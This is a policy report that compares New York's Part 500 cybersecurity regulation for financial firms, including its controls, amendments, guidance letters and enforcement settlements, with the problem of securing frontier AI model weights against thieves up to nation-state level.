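# Lessons from New York's Financial Cybersecurity Rules for Protecting Frontier AI Model Weights

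## What are New York's cybersecurity rules, and why compare them with the protection of AI models?

Part 500 is a New York State regulation that requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to protect their computer systems and the customer data on them. Its formal citation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, gives its place in the state's code of rules. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS, or simply the Department) wrote and enforces the regulation, which took effect on 1 March 2017. Firms that must comply, known as covered entities, have to run certain security controls, put a named person in charge of cybersecurity, report serious incidents within 72 hours and sign a statement every year about whether they complied.

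The Department now also houses the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The office will receive safety reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the general-purpose AI models requiring the most computation, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 give the Department broad power to write and enforce rules under the RAISE Act, the state's law on those developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Such a developer's most valuable asset is the file containing its model's weights, which foreign intelligence services have good reason to want. This report compares the two because the Department has years of experience in making firms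 guard their data, and some of that experience may apply to the harder task of protecting weights.

### The Department and the origin of its rules

A state law created the Department in 2011 by merging New York's Banking Department with its Insurance Department, according to the New York State Archives. Insurance Business' *New York State Department of Financial Services* reports that the Department has a staff of over 1,350 and supervises more than 3,000 firms with nearly $10 trillion in combined assets. A firm needs the Department's licence to run a state-chartered bank or sell insurance in New York, which gives the Department strong leverage when it tells firms how to operate.

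The Department's interest in cybersecurity began with surveys. In May 2014 the Department and Governor Andrew Cuomo published the results of a yearlong survey of 154 New York banks. The Associated Press (2014) reported that most of the banks had been targets of malicious software and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up information such as passwords) in the previous three years. That October the Department asked 40 banks about their outside suppliers, many of which can reach into a bank's own systems. One bank in three did not require suppliers to tell it about a breach, according to Carlton Fields' *NYDFS Report Foreshadows New Cyber Security Regulations*. An intruder could therefore get in through a supplier without the bank hearing of it. Large data thefts at the retailers Target and Home Depot and the health insurer Anthem also helped prompt the new rules, according to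 Reuters' *Here's When New York State's Cybersecurity Rules Take Effect* (2017).

The Department published a first draft on 13 September 2016 and meant it to apply from the following January. Firms complained that it was onerous and that they needed more time. On 28 December the Department postponed the start and issued a revised draft that loosened some requirements. The final text followed on 16 February 2017, with duties phased in from 180 days after the March start date. Morgan Lewis' *New York DFS Finalizes First-in-the-Nation Cybersecurity Regulations for Financial Services Industry* (2017) gives this chronology. The state itself claimed the rules were "first in the nation", and outside lawyers repeated the phrase. The Department did not need a new statute to issue them. Arnold & Porter's *Redline Comparison of Revised Proposed 23 NYCRR 500* (2017) reproduces the regulation's opening,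 in which Superintendent Maria T. Vullo, then the Department's head, issues it under powers that the Financial Services Law already gave her.

New York's rules were meant to protect both consumers' private data and the "safety and soundness" of the financial industry, according to the governor's announcement, carried in Finextra's *New York cybersecurity rules to come into force on 1 March*. "Safety and soundness" is bank supervisors' term for a firm's ability to stay solvent and keep working. Most state data laws at the time protected only consumers' data. Squire Patton Boggs' *New York Is Raising the Cybersecurity Bar* (2017) contrasts them with Part 500, which covers the information systems themselves as well as the non-public information on them. Part 500 would therefore still apply to an attack that scrambled a bank's ledgers without exposing any customer's data.

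The introduction to the New York State Department of Financial Services' 2016 draft, *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies*, lists nation-states, terrorist organisations and independent criminals as threats, in that order. The order is weak evidence of the Department's priorities, because the attacks that banks had described in the 2014 survey were attempts to take over accounts and steal identities, which are mostly the work of criminals seeking money. Naming foreign states as a threat also doesn't mean that a regulator has chosen controls that would stop one.

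### What model weights are, and why a theft is final

AI models like those behind today's chatbots learn by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called model weights, until their outputs improve. After training, the weights are stored in files, which take up terabytes for a frontier model. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model without the developer's involvement.

The standard work on guarding weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organisation RAND (2024). It concentrates on weights rather than an AI company's other secrets because all the expensive inputs go into producing them. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, on top of the data and the research. A competitor who wants to build an equal model honestly has to pay for all of that again, while someone who steals the weights needs only the model's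 architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture, the design into which the weights fit, from the weights themselves. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These figures are from 2024 and newer models have since overtaken the ones described, but the argument depends only on the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of using one.

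Theft of a model's weights threatens the public as well as the developer's investment, because the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A company that serves its model over the internet can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for such requests, and close accounts. The company can't monitor a copy running on a thief's own machines, and the thief can retrain that copy until it stops refusing.

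Such losses have already occurred. RAND describes one then-leading model, and perhaps a second, as "irreversibly leaked", and cites press reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. A developer may not notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Even a developer that notices cannot reverse the leak, because it has no way to alter or switch off a copy on somebody else's hardware, or to confirm that a thief who promises to delete the file has deleted every copy.

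A bank can usually limit the damage from a theft better than an AI developer can, because it can cancel a stolen card, reset a password and repay a customer. Nobody can recall a stolen social security number or medical record, but the harm falls mainly on the person it describes, whom the firm can at least identify and compensate. Stolen weights give the thief a working capability that he can use against people who have never dealt with the developer. The stolen model becomes somewhat less valuable as newer models appear, but it keeps all its capabilities. A security rule for weights therefore has to provide nearly all its benefit before the first successful copy. Rules that mainly speed up the response to a theft are much less useful here than in banking.

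Model weights are bulky and can stay in one place, which helps the defender. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread across documents, chat messages and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. Most people who use a model don't need to read the weights file, so a developer can limit them to a narrow interface. But paying customers expect the model to be available at all hours, so the developer can't just keep the weights offline.

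### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

Calling a system secure is not very informative without specifying the attacker. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks at the OC level with the same number. The examples in the table are simplified illustrations of RAND's definitions.

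| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | A plain example | Matching level of protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who tries one known trick on thousands of websites | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for any firm with weak defences | SL2: likely stops most such attempts |
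| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with fewer resources but real access | An extortion gang, or a disgruntled researcher who copies files before resigning | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: routine operations by leading state-level attackers | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing | A foreign intelligence agency working through its ordinary list of targets | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
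| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built over decades | One of the few operations that a leading power ranks above all others | SL5: could plausibly stop most such operations |

State intelligence services belong in OC4 and OC5. Besides having larger budgets than OC3 attackers, they can intercept communications networks and give their operatives legal cover. Each class also includes the capacities of those below it. OC3 includes the disgruntled researcher, and an intelligence service can bribe or blackmail such a person or place its own researcher in the company. By RAND's definition, the top cyber powers can each mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year.

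The definitions become more tentative towards the top of the scale. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most routine state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones.

The caution reflects how RAND built the scale. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and asked how feasible each would be for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. It then placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it protects against, and made adjustments after further consultation. The experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The public record is also a poor check on the estimates for OC4 and OC5, since most of the advanced intrusions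 that come to light had gone on for years before discovery. The upper levels therefore rest on informed judgement that nobody has been able to test against such attackers. RAND offers its lists of measures as a guide and says they are not intended as a compliance standard. Even so, the scale can be used to ask which class of thief any bank-style control would stop.

### Three ways to regulate security

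A regulator can try to make firms secure in three ways. It can prescribe controls, such as multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity besides the password, for every remote login. It can require a management process, in which each firm assesses its own risks, writes a programme to deal with them and keeps it up to date. Or it can require a result and let the firm choose the means. For model weights, the rule might be that a hired team of expert intruders must try to extract the file and fail.

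Prescribed controls are easy to check, but they go out of date, and RAND warns that too rigid a list can draw attention away from what a particular organisation needs. A required process adapts better, but firms following the same flexible framework can reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough. RAND finds this tolerable where a firm mainly bears its own losses, but a problem where everyone else bears them too, as with model weights. Requiring a result works best in some fields, but in security the result is hard to observe. A year without a known theft may mean that the defences held, or that a theft went undetected. RAND defines each of its security levels by a result (stopping a class of attacker) and also lists controls that experts think would achieve it.

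Part 500 mixes prescribed controls with a required process. Alston & Bird's *NY Governor Cuomo Announces Final NYDFS Cybersecurity Regulations* (2017) calls the rules "uniquely prescriptive" and warns that compliance with federal rules would not be enough. It also treats the risk assessment, which is part of the required process, as the foundation of the regulation. New York officials stressed the process and presented the regulation as "risk based", according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *New York Financial Services Cybersecurity Regulations Go Into Effect on March 1st* (2017). Part 500 requires a firm to have a programme designed to protect its data and systems, but it does not require a result, so a firm with a sound programme can still suffer a breach without having broken the rule.

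Three of the Department's tools could in principle work outside finance. The first is annual certification, in which a firm signs a statement that it materially complied with Part 500 during the year. Since a 2023 amendment, a firm that did not comply must sign an acknowledgment of that instead. The second is the accountability of the chief information security officer (CISO), who is responsible for a firm's cybersecurity programme. The third is breach reporting, under which firms must tell the Department about serious incidents within 72 hours.

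Little about the three tools is specific to banking, and a legislature could attach them to any set of controls, including one written for model weights. A separate RAND report on compliance has already drawn lessons for frontier AI from other sectors, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a working regime needs a capable institution, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. New York's tools help mainly with verification and enforcement. They do not supply the security requirements, and a signature, a responsible officer or a prompt report can add only limited protection if the underlying controls were not designed to stop a nation-state attacker.

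## What do the rules require a firm to do?

The security controls are in sections 500.2 to 500.16 of Part 500. Most of the current wording comes from an amendment that took effect on 1 November 2023. The Department's official text, *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500*, shows the deleted 2017 wording in brackets. On the whole, the amendment prescribes more of the controls instead of leaving them to each firm's judgement.

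### Who must comply

Section 500.1 defines a covered entity as any person who operates, or is required to operate, under a licence, charter or similar authorisation under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws. A "person" can be an individual, so the term covers self-employed insurance agents as well as global banks. Part 500 does not apply to an AI developer of any size that neither holds nor needs such an authorisation.

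A covered entity has to secure all its information systems, including those with no financial purpose. Some firms asked the Department to limit the regulation to systems that support licensed business. The lawyer Matthew Levine recounts in *Reading the Fine Print* that the Department refused because an intruder who breaks into an unrelated system may be able to move from there to customer data. The "nonpublic information" that firms must protect includes health records, personal identifiers such as social security numbers, and business information whose disclosure would seriously harm the firm. A model's weights would meet that definition if a covered entity held them.

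Small firms get a limited exemption under section 500.19(a). A firm qualifies if it has fewer than 20 employees and contractors, less than $7.5 million in yearly revenue, or less than $15 million in assets. An exempt firm doesn't need a CISO, penetration tests, encryption or an incident plan, but it must still assess its risks, limit access and oversee its suppliers. Since the amendment it must also use MFA for remote logins and most administrator accounts. A firm's size is a rough guide to how much customer data it holds, but it would be a poor guide for model weights, since a company with 19 staff can hold a copy of a very capable model.

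The amendment created a category for larger firms, called Class A companies. A Class A company has had at least $20 million in revenue in each of the last two years, counting its own business everywhere and its affiliates' business in New York. It must also have either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, counting affiliates anywhere in the world. Affiliates count only if they share systems, security resources or part of a security programme with the firm.

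Class A companies have extra duties:

- They must conduct independent audits of their security programmes (500.2(c)).
- They must monitor what administrators do, run software that manages access to administrator accounts, and block commonly used passwords (500.7(c)).
- They must install endpoint detection and response, which is software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an intruder, and collect their security logs in one place (500.14(b)).

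### The risk assessment

Section 500.2(b) requires each firm to base its security programme on a risk assessment. The firm identifies what could go wrong with its systems, estimates how serious each risk is, and ranks the risks. It has to consider harm to customers, other organisations and critical infrastructure as well as to itself. Section 500.9 requires the firm to update the assessment at least once a year and whenever a change in its business or in technology materially changes its cyber risk.

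The assessment then determines how strictly the firm applies many of the controls. A bank that ranks its payment servers as the most likely target would be expected to scan them more often than its meeting-room booking system, and to give fewer people access to them.

Section 500.9 does not specify which attackers a firm should plan for. A regional insurer could carry out a careful risk assessment under Part 500, reasonably decide that criminals are its main problem, and end up with a programme that was never meant to stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND's security levels, by contrast, are defined by the attackers they are meant to stop.

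### The main controls

The table shows what the regulation specifies for each main control and what the firm decides. For some controls, the CISO may approve a substitute in writing.

| Control | Fixed by the rule | Left to the firm | CISO-approved substitute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access limits (500.7) | Users get only the access their jobs require; the firm reviews access yearly and ends it promptly when people leave | How to apply the limits to each system | Only for the Class A duty to block common passwords |
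| MFA (500.12) | Everyone uses it to reach any of the firm's systems | Which factors to combine | Yes, if reasonably equivalent or more secure |
| Encryption (500.15) | Covers nonpublic information in storage and in transit over external networks | The method, within industry standards | Only for stored data, if encryption is infeasible |
| Penetration tests (500.5) | At least yearly, from inside and outside the firm's systems | Whether to use staff or outsiders | No |
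| Vulnerability scans (500.5) | Automated scans, manual review of systems they miss, and new scans after material changes | How often to scan otherwise | No |
| Monitoring (500.14) | The firm monitors users, guards against malicious code and trains staff yearly | Which tools to use and how closely to watch | Only for the extra Class A tools |
| Asset inventory (500.13) | Records each system's owner, location, sensitivity, end-of-support date and recovery target, where applicable | How often to update it | No |
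| Data disposal (500.13) | The firm periodically destroys personal and health data it no longer needs | How often; it may keep data if targeted disposal isn't feasible | No |
| Supplier oversight (500.11) | A written policy on minimum security practices, vetting and periodic reassessment | How much to demand of each supplier | No |
| Incident and recovery plans (500.16) | Written plans, protected backups and yearly tests of both | The detail of the plans | No |

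The 2017 version of the MFA rule required MFA for people who connected to a firm's internal network from outside. For other access, it let the firm choose "effective controls" based on its risk assessment. The amended rule now requires MFA for anyone who uses any of the firm's systems, including employees in the office. The amendment also removed text messages from the examples of a second factor, but did not ban them.

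The 2017 rule let firms use substitutes for encryption, both for stored data and for data in transit, if encryption was infeasible. The Department removed the option for data in transit. Section 500.15 still doesn't cover data moving within the firm's own network or data that a running program is using. The gap for data in use would matter for model weights, which have to be loaded into memory whenever the model answers a customer.

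A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. Under the 2017 rule, a firm with effective continuous monitoring could skip the test, according to the New York State Bar Association. Now every firm without an exemption must run one each year. A firm doesn't have to pass, but if the testers get in, it must fix the flaws they used in a "timely" way, starting with the most dangerous. The regulation sets no deadline in days.

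The audit-trail rule in section 500.6 requires firms to be able to reconstruct material financial transactions and to keep records that help them detect and respond to attacks. The amendment did not change this rule.

The rules are weaker for suppliers, because the Department does not supervise a bank's cloud provider under Part 500 and the bank has to pass requirements on by contract. Section 500.11 lists what the bank's guidelines should cover where applicable, such as the supplier's use of MFA and encryption and its duty to tell the bank about an incident. How well this works depends on the bank's bargaining power, which may be slight against a very large cloud company.

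The recovery rules in section 500.16 are among the most detailed in the regulation. Firms must plan how to restore critical data, test that they can do it, and analyse the root cause of any serious incident. This is sensible protection against ransomware, where an attacker locks a firm's files and demands payment. But backups don't help when an attacker copies the files, and each backup of a model's weights is another copy to guard.

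The Department phased in the new duties over two years. Changes to incident reporting and the annual certification applied from 1 December 2023. Most other changes, including the Class A audits, applied from 29 April 2024. The requirements for encryption, incident planning and governance followed on 1 November 2024. Firms had until 1 May 2025 to put in place access limits, vulnerability scans and the extra Class A monitoring tools, and until 1 November 2025 for universal MFA and the asset inventory.

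### What the industry objected to

The Department published a draft of the amendment in November 2022 and a revised draft in June 2023. The financial industry's main objection was that the amendment would take away flexibility. In a joint letter, two trade associations for banks and securities firms, SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute (2023), pointed out that the draft required a more thorough risk assessment and then imposed many controls whatever the assessment found. They argued that if the assessments were good, the Department should let firms choose their controls based on them. They wanted risk-based wording for several requirements, including encryption, the asset inventory and MFA on administrator accounts.

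In a 92-page response to comments, the Department said these were minimum practices that all covered entities should follow "regardless of their risk assessment", as Levine quotes it. It added that it generally tries not to require particular technologies. The disagreement is mainly about whether a regulator can trust a firm's own view of its risks. The case for a fixed minimum is strongest where outsiders bear much of the loss, as they do with model weights.

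The Department did drop its proposed requirements for outside checks after industry groups objected. The first draft (NYDFS 2022) would have required Class A companies to hire external auditors every year and to have outside experts assess their risks every three years. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute replied that a full review of a large firm's programme can take up to nine months, and that external auditors unfamiliar with a firm had produced inaccurate findings. NYDFS's *Revised Proposed Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) dropped the outside risk assessments and allowed internal auditors. The final text also dropped the yearly schedule, so a Class A company now plans its audits around its own risk assessment. No firm now has to let outsiders routinely check its security, except the Department's own examiners.

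The Department made other concessions too. The first draft required the board to approve a firm's security policies every year. In June 2023 the Department called objections to this "unpersuasive", but the final text lets a senior officer approve the policies instead. The Department also limited the recovery plans to disruptions with a cyber cause and dropped a duty to report every break-in to an administrator account. It agreed that firms need only certify "material" compliance, and that a lapse of 24 hours counts as a violation only if it is material.

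But the Department expanded the MFA requirement, even though the trade associations had asked for a narrower one. The first draft required MFA for remote access, outside applications holding nonpublic information, and administrator accounts. The revised draft required it for everyone on every system and gave firms six more months to comply. The Department also kept the Class A category, which the associations wanted to abolish or restrict to much larger firms. It reasoned that big firms have more complicated systems and bigger security budgets, and that a breach at one of them could do more damage.

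The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, objected to the whole approach, which it called "prescribe-and-penalize". It wanted a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for firms that could show they had complied. The Chamber argued that if the Department believed its rules were right, a firm that followed them should not be liable when an attacker got in anyway. The Department declined to add a safe harbour. It was particularly worried that if it protected firms that admitted noncompliance, many might file an admission just to avoid enforcement.

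That reply doesn't really answer the Chamber, which had asked for protection for firms that did comply. A better answer is that Part 500 is a minimum. A firm that meets it has taken basic precautions, but these may not be enough if its data is unusually valuable, and a safe harbour would give such a firm less reason to do more.

The Chamber also warned that compliance work takes staff away from defence. It cited a speaker at a 2022 workshop who said a 2016 industry survey had found that security chiefs' teams spent 40% of their time on compliance. The survey is older than Part 500, so it doesn't measure how much time these rules take, but it suggests that new rules would add to the work of teams already busy complying with others.

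Firms that admit noncompliance have to describe their security gaps to the Department. The trade associations SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute complained that a thief who obtained those filings would have "a roadmap" for an attack. This complaint deserves more attention from anyone designing rules for AI companies, because an intelligence service that wanted a model's weights might well find it easier to break into the regulator first.

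### How the rules keep up with new threats

Amending the regulation is slow. Three years passed between the first published draft in November 2022 and the last compliance date in November 2025. In the meantime, the Department can rely on loosely worded duties, such as "timely" repair of a flaw or encryption that meets "industry standards", which can become stricter without any change to the text.

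The Department also issues guidance letters that explain how it thinks existing rules apply to a new problem. In 2023 it declined to add a separate section on AI to Part 500, but said it expected firms to cover AI in their risk assessments. It issued a letter on AI and cybersecurity in October 2024. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the letter imposed no new requirements.

On 21 May 2026 the Department issued two more letters. One warned CISOs about frontier AI models that make it faster and easier to find and exploit software flaws. The Department was probably reacting to Anthropic's model Mythos, which had reportedly found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, according to Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues (2026), in *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks from Frontier AI*. The other letter listed measures for a "heightened" threat environment,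 in which cyber risks are "significantly elevated", as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. It names the release of frontier AI models as one possible cause, along with geopolitical events.

The letter to CISOs recommends that firms update their risk assessments and consider fixing known flaws faster. It also advises them to test AI-generated code before using it, map the outside software and suppliers they depend on, and check that their logs and alerts are good enough. Some measures in the companion letter go further than Part 500. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) mentions phishing-resistant MFA and dividing a network into segments so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. Part 500 requires MFA but does not say it must resist phishing.

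Neither letter is legally binding. The Department says the guidance creates no new legal requirements and describes the measures as best practices that may go "beyond the explicit minimum controls" of Part 500 (quoted in Data Protection Report, *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment*, 2026). Whether a firm should adopt a measure depends on its circumstances, so it can decline one if it has a good reason.

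The letters have more force in practice than this suggests. *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, matches each recommendation to a binding section of Part 500. It also reports that the Department has cited earlier letters in consent orders, the negotiated settlements that end many of its enforcement cases. Suppose a bank still takes 60 days to repair a serious flaw in an internet-facing server. The Department could not penalise the bank for ignoring the letter, but it could argue that 60 days is no longer "timely" under section 500.5 and that the bank should have reconsidered its schedule under section 500.9 once it knew about the new models. Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask firms how they weighed the recommendations.

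Letters therefore let the Department raise expectations fairly quickly, but they leave firms less certain about what is required. A firm may not learn what "timely" means until the Department brings a case. It is also unclear when a heightened threat environment would end. Data Protection Report predicts that it will become "the new normal" as developers keep releasing stronger models. If so, the extra measures would effectively be permanent without having gone through rulemaking.

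The May letters treat frontier models as a danger to banks and do not address theft of the models. The Department could send AI developers a similar letter about weight security, but it would carry similar force only if a binding rule already required developers to assess the risk of weight theft and act on it.

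## How has the Department enforced the rules?

The Department enforces Part 500 mainly by negotiating settlements with firms that have already lost data to criminals. It brought its first charges in July 2020, and by November 2026 it had settled with at least 32 firms for more than $153 million. Over half of that money came from three cryptocurrency companies whose cases also involved money-laundering controls. In most other cases, a firm paid a few million dollars, often three or four years after the attack, for lacking a precaution the rules required.

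### How a case proceeds

Most cases start when a breach comes to light, usually because the firm reports it. Others start when the Department's examiners find a problem during an inspection. Around September 2020, examiners checking whether Residential Mortgage Services complied with the Banking Law found a 2019 breach that the firm had never reported, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Issues Second Enforcement Action Under Cyber Rules* (2021).

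Investigators then compare the firm's controls with Part 500. If they find violations, the Department and the firm usually negotiate a consent order, in which the firm pays a penalty and agrees to fix the problems. The Department publishes the order with its findings.

The Department can also file charges and hold a hearing. This is "fairly rare", a former enforcement lawyer at the Department said in Law360's *NY Cybersecurity Rules Pack Wallop in Enforcement Debut*. The Department filed charges in its first Part 500 case, against the title insurer First American, whose website had left customers' documents open to anyone with a web browser. NYDFS's *Statement of Charges and Notice of Hearing* (2020) set a hearing for that October, but the dispute lasted until November 2023, when First American agreed to pay $1 million. *Cyber(in)security*, by Fava, Falcon and Hasler, describes this sum as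 relatively small.

### How large a fine can be

Part 500 sets no fines of its own. The maximum fine comes from older statutes and depends on the firm's licence. Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 44* gives the limits for banks and other lenders, and the New York State Senate publishes those for insurers. New York State Senate's *Section 408 Civil penalty* applies to violations that neither of those laws covers.

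| Type of firm | Ordinary maximum | Higher maximums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks | $5,000 a day for each violation | $25,000 a day if, for example, the violation is part of a pattern; for knowing violations that threaten the bank's survival, $250,000 or 1% of its assets a day, whichever is less |
| Mortgage lenders, money transmitters and similar firms | $2,500 a day for each violation | $15,000 and $75,000 a day on similar grounds |
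| Insurers and insurance agents | $1,000 for each wilful offence | None in the same provision |
| Others under the Financial Services Law | $1,000 for each violation | $5,000 for intentional fraud and some lending offences |

Because the penalty limits are daily, a mortgage lender that goes a year without MFA could owe up to $912,500 for that one violation, even at the lowest rate.

For insurers, the size of a penalty depends on how the Department counts violations. In the First American case, it argued that every exposed item of nonpublic information was a separate violation worth up to $1,000, as Mintz's *NYDFS First Cybersecurity Enforcement Action* (2020) explains. On that theory, a leak of a million records could bring a $1 billion penalty. The argument looks vulnerable because section 408, on which the Department relied, leaves penalties for insurers to the Insurance Law, which requires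 wilfulness. The case settled for $1 million, the maximum for 1,000 exposed records on the Department's theory, and the settlement left the question open.

Under Section 500.20, a single prohibited act or a single failure to do what the rules require is a violation. Justia's *Section 500.20* gives two examples: allowing unauthorized access to nonpublic information because of noncompliance, and materially failing to comply with any section for 24 hours. A firm can therefore violate the rules without suffering a breach.

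The same section lists 16 factors that the Department must consider when it sets a penalty. A firm can expect a lower penalty if it cooperated, acted in good faith, told affected customers promptly or followed a recognised security framework. Ignoring examiners' earlier warnings, giving false information or letting a problem persist counts against a firm. The Department also considers the firm's finances and the harm to consumers. The section gives no weights or dollar amounts, so a firm can't calculate its likely penalty.

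None of the named factors concerns the attacker's skill. A bank that lost data to a foreign intelligence service could ask for leniency on that basis only under the final factor, which covers whatever else "justice and the public interest require".

### The settlements so far

The table lists the settlements the Department has announced under Part 500. Where a firm suffered several attacks, the delay is measured from the last one. A dash means no single attack was central to the case.

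| Firm | Attack | Order | Delay in years | Main failures found | Penalty | Remedial duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residential Mortgage Services | Break-in to an email account, 2019 | March 2021 | About 2 | Unreported breach, poor investigation | $1.5m | Submit an incident response plan |
| National Securities | Phishing, 2018–2020 | April 2021 | About 1 | Missing MFA, late reports | $3m | Improve controls; pay without insurance money |
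| First Unum and Paul Revere | Phishing, 2018 and 2019 | May 2021 | 1.6 | Missing MFA | $1.8m | Improve controls |
| Carnival | Phishing and ransomware, 2019–2021 | June 2022 | About 1 | Missing MFA, late report | $5m | Give up its New York insurance licences |
| Robinhood Crypto | – | August 2022 | – | Weak security programme and money-laundering controls | $30m | Hire an independent consultant |
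| EyeMed | Phishing, mid-2020 | October 2022 | 2.3 | Missing MFA, shared password | $4.5m | New risk assessment and action plan |
| Coinbase | – | January 2023 | – | Weak money-laundering controls, late incident report | $50m | Spend $50m on compliance; accept a monitor |
| bitFlyer USA | – | May 2023 | – | Inadequate risk assessment | $1.2m | Bring the programme into compliance |
| OneMain | – | May 2023 | – | Poor password security, default passwords | $4.25m | Repair the gaps |
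| First American | Documents exposed on its website, May 2019 | November 2023 | 4.5 | Did not put written policies into practice | $1m | Better protection of customer data |
| Genesis Global Trading | – | January 2024 | – | Weak security and money-laundering controls | $8m | Give up its virtual-currency licence |
| GEICO and Travelers | Theft through insurance quoting tools, 2020–2021 | November 2024 | 3 to 4 | Weak protection of customer data | $11.3m together | Better login checks and monitoring |
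| PayPal | Logins with stolen passwords, December 2022 | January 2025 | 2.1 | Untrained staff, exposed tax forms | $2m | PayPal had already made repairs |
| Healthplex | Phishing, late 2021 | August 2025 | 3.7 | Missing MFA, old emails, late report | $2m | Independent audit of MFA |
| Eight auto insurers | Theft through quoting tools, 2021 | October 2025 | About 4 | Weak protection of quoting tools | $19.1m together | Review who can reach customer data |
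| Delta Dental (two companies) | Unknown flaw in file-transfer software, May 2023 | April 2026 | 2.9 | Old files, no incident policy, late report | $2.25m | Continue repairs |
| Order Express | Ransomware, September 2022 | August 2026 | 3.9 | Generic risk assessment, narrow patching policy | $250,000 | Order Express had already made repairs |
| Rocket Mortgage | Email break-ins, 2019–2021 | November 2026 | 5.2 | Missing MFA, late reports, no disposal policy | $2m | Audit MFA within 90 days |
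| Mr. Cooper | Impersonation of staff by phone, October 2023 | November 2026 | 3.1 | Missing MFA, no full risk assessment for almost four years | $4.75m | Audit MFA within 90 days |

In October 2025 the Department counted more than $144 million in fines against 27 firms, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Auto Insurance Providers to Pay New York $19M Over Data Breaches* (2025). The penalties in the table up to that month total $144.7 million, so the table is probably complete to that point. The Department has since settled with five more firms for $9.25 million, which brings the total to about $154 million.

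Robinhood Crypto, Coinbase and Genesis paid $88 million, or 61%, of the October 2025 total. Goodwin's *NYDFS Escalates and Expands Cybersecurity Enforcement* (2022) notes that one of the Department's orders that year covered violations of its virtual-currency, money-transmitter and transaction-monitoring rules as well as Part 500. That order was against Robinhood Crypto. In each of the three companies' cases, the Department set a single penalty for all the violations, so outsiders cannot tell how much was for cybersecurity. Excluding the three companies, penalties through November 2026 total about $66 million over more than five years.

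Enforcing Part 500 is a small part of the Department's work. The Department collected $575 million in penalties of all kinds in the five years to October 2026, according to *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026). Part 500 settlements made up about a quarter of that, or 9% without the three cryptocurrency cases.

### Four cases

**Healthplex** manages dental insurance. One of its employees received an email about an incoming fax and typed a username and password into a fake login page. The thief could then read more than 100,000 emails that had accumulated over 20 years, as Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail* describes. The emails included health records and other private data on tens of thousands of people.

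Healthplex had previously used MFA on its email. When it moved to Microsoft's Office 365 in 2021, it did not turn MFA on for web access, according to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*. With MFA, the stolen password alone would not have opened the account. Healthplex also had no policy for deleting old email, which made the theft much larger.

The law firm Pillsbury reports that Healthplex took more than four months to tell the Department about a cybersecurity incident, though the limit is 72 hours. The Department also found that Healthplex had wrongly certified its compliance for four years in a row. Healthplex paid $2 million and had to hire an independent auditor to check its MFA.

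**The eight auto insurers.** Car insurers have online tools that give customers and agents price quotes. In 2021 attackers used these tools to collect driver's licence numbers and dates of birth, which the insurers' systems displayed or passed along while preparing a quote. The attackers didn't need to get into the insurers' internal networks. LexBlog reports that in similar attacks on GEICO and Travelers, criminals used the data to claim unemployment benefits in other people's names during the pandemic.

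The Department investigated the whole industry and settled with eight insurers on the same day. Hartford paid the most, $3 million, and Hagerty the least, $1.85 million. Farmers and Infinity had also reported their incidents late. All eight agreed to review how outsiders could reach the customer information on their systems.

Two companies belonging to **Delta Dental**, a dental insurer, used a program called MOVEit to exchange files with customers and medical offices. In 2023 attackers exploited a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw with no repair yet) in MOVEit and took a large number of files containing social security numbers, bank details and patient records. The Department warned firms about the flaw on 2 June, but the attackers had already stolen the files in late May.

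NYDFS's *Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow Secures $2.25 Million Cybersecurity Settlement With Delta Dental* (2026) says that inadequate incident response procedures "allowed" the attackers to exploit the software. That is hard to accept, since a company uses an incident response plan after an attack has begun, and no plan would have fixed a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about.

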